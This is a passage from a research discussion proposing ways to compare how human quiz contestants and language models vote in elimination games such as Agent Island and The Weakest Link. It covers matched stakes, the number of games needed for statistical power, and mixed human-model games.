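Television quiz contestants and language models play under many different conditions, so differences in how they vote can't be attributed to the players alone. The contestants build a shared prize and play for real money, in front of a host, with no transcript to reread.

The simplest solution is to have people play Agent Island. They would type under anonymous labels, with the same order of play, message limits, and access to the game record as the models. People would need a prize that matters to them, and models would need a stated reward in the game. These stakes can't be identical, so researchers should run games with small and large rewards for both groups and see whether the difference between people and models persists.

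Alternatively, researchers could have models play *The Weakest Link* with the same questions, a growing common prize, a head-to-head final and no private talk. Models would then have the same reasons as people to keep or remove strong players, and researchers could measure strength by counting right and wrong answers.

Either comparison would take many games. British quiz contestants cast 43% of their last votes against the stronger opponent. Researchers would need about 800 last votes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point difference from that rate. Each game supplies three, so each group would need around 270 games, or more if votes in the same game depend on each other.

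Games that mix people and models would show whether they treat each other differently. *Time to Talk* is a step towards this, although it uses Mafia, which, like Werewolf, has secret teams. Only 59.6% of the people could identify the model afterwards, so researchers can run such games without everyone knowing which player is the model. People who do know might vote against the model because it is a model, or keep it as an easy opponent for the final.
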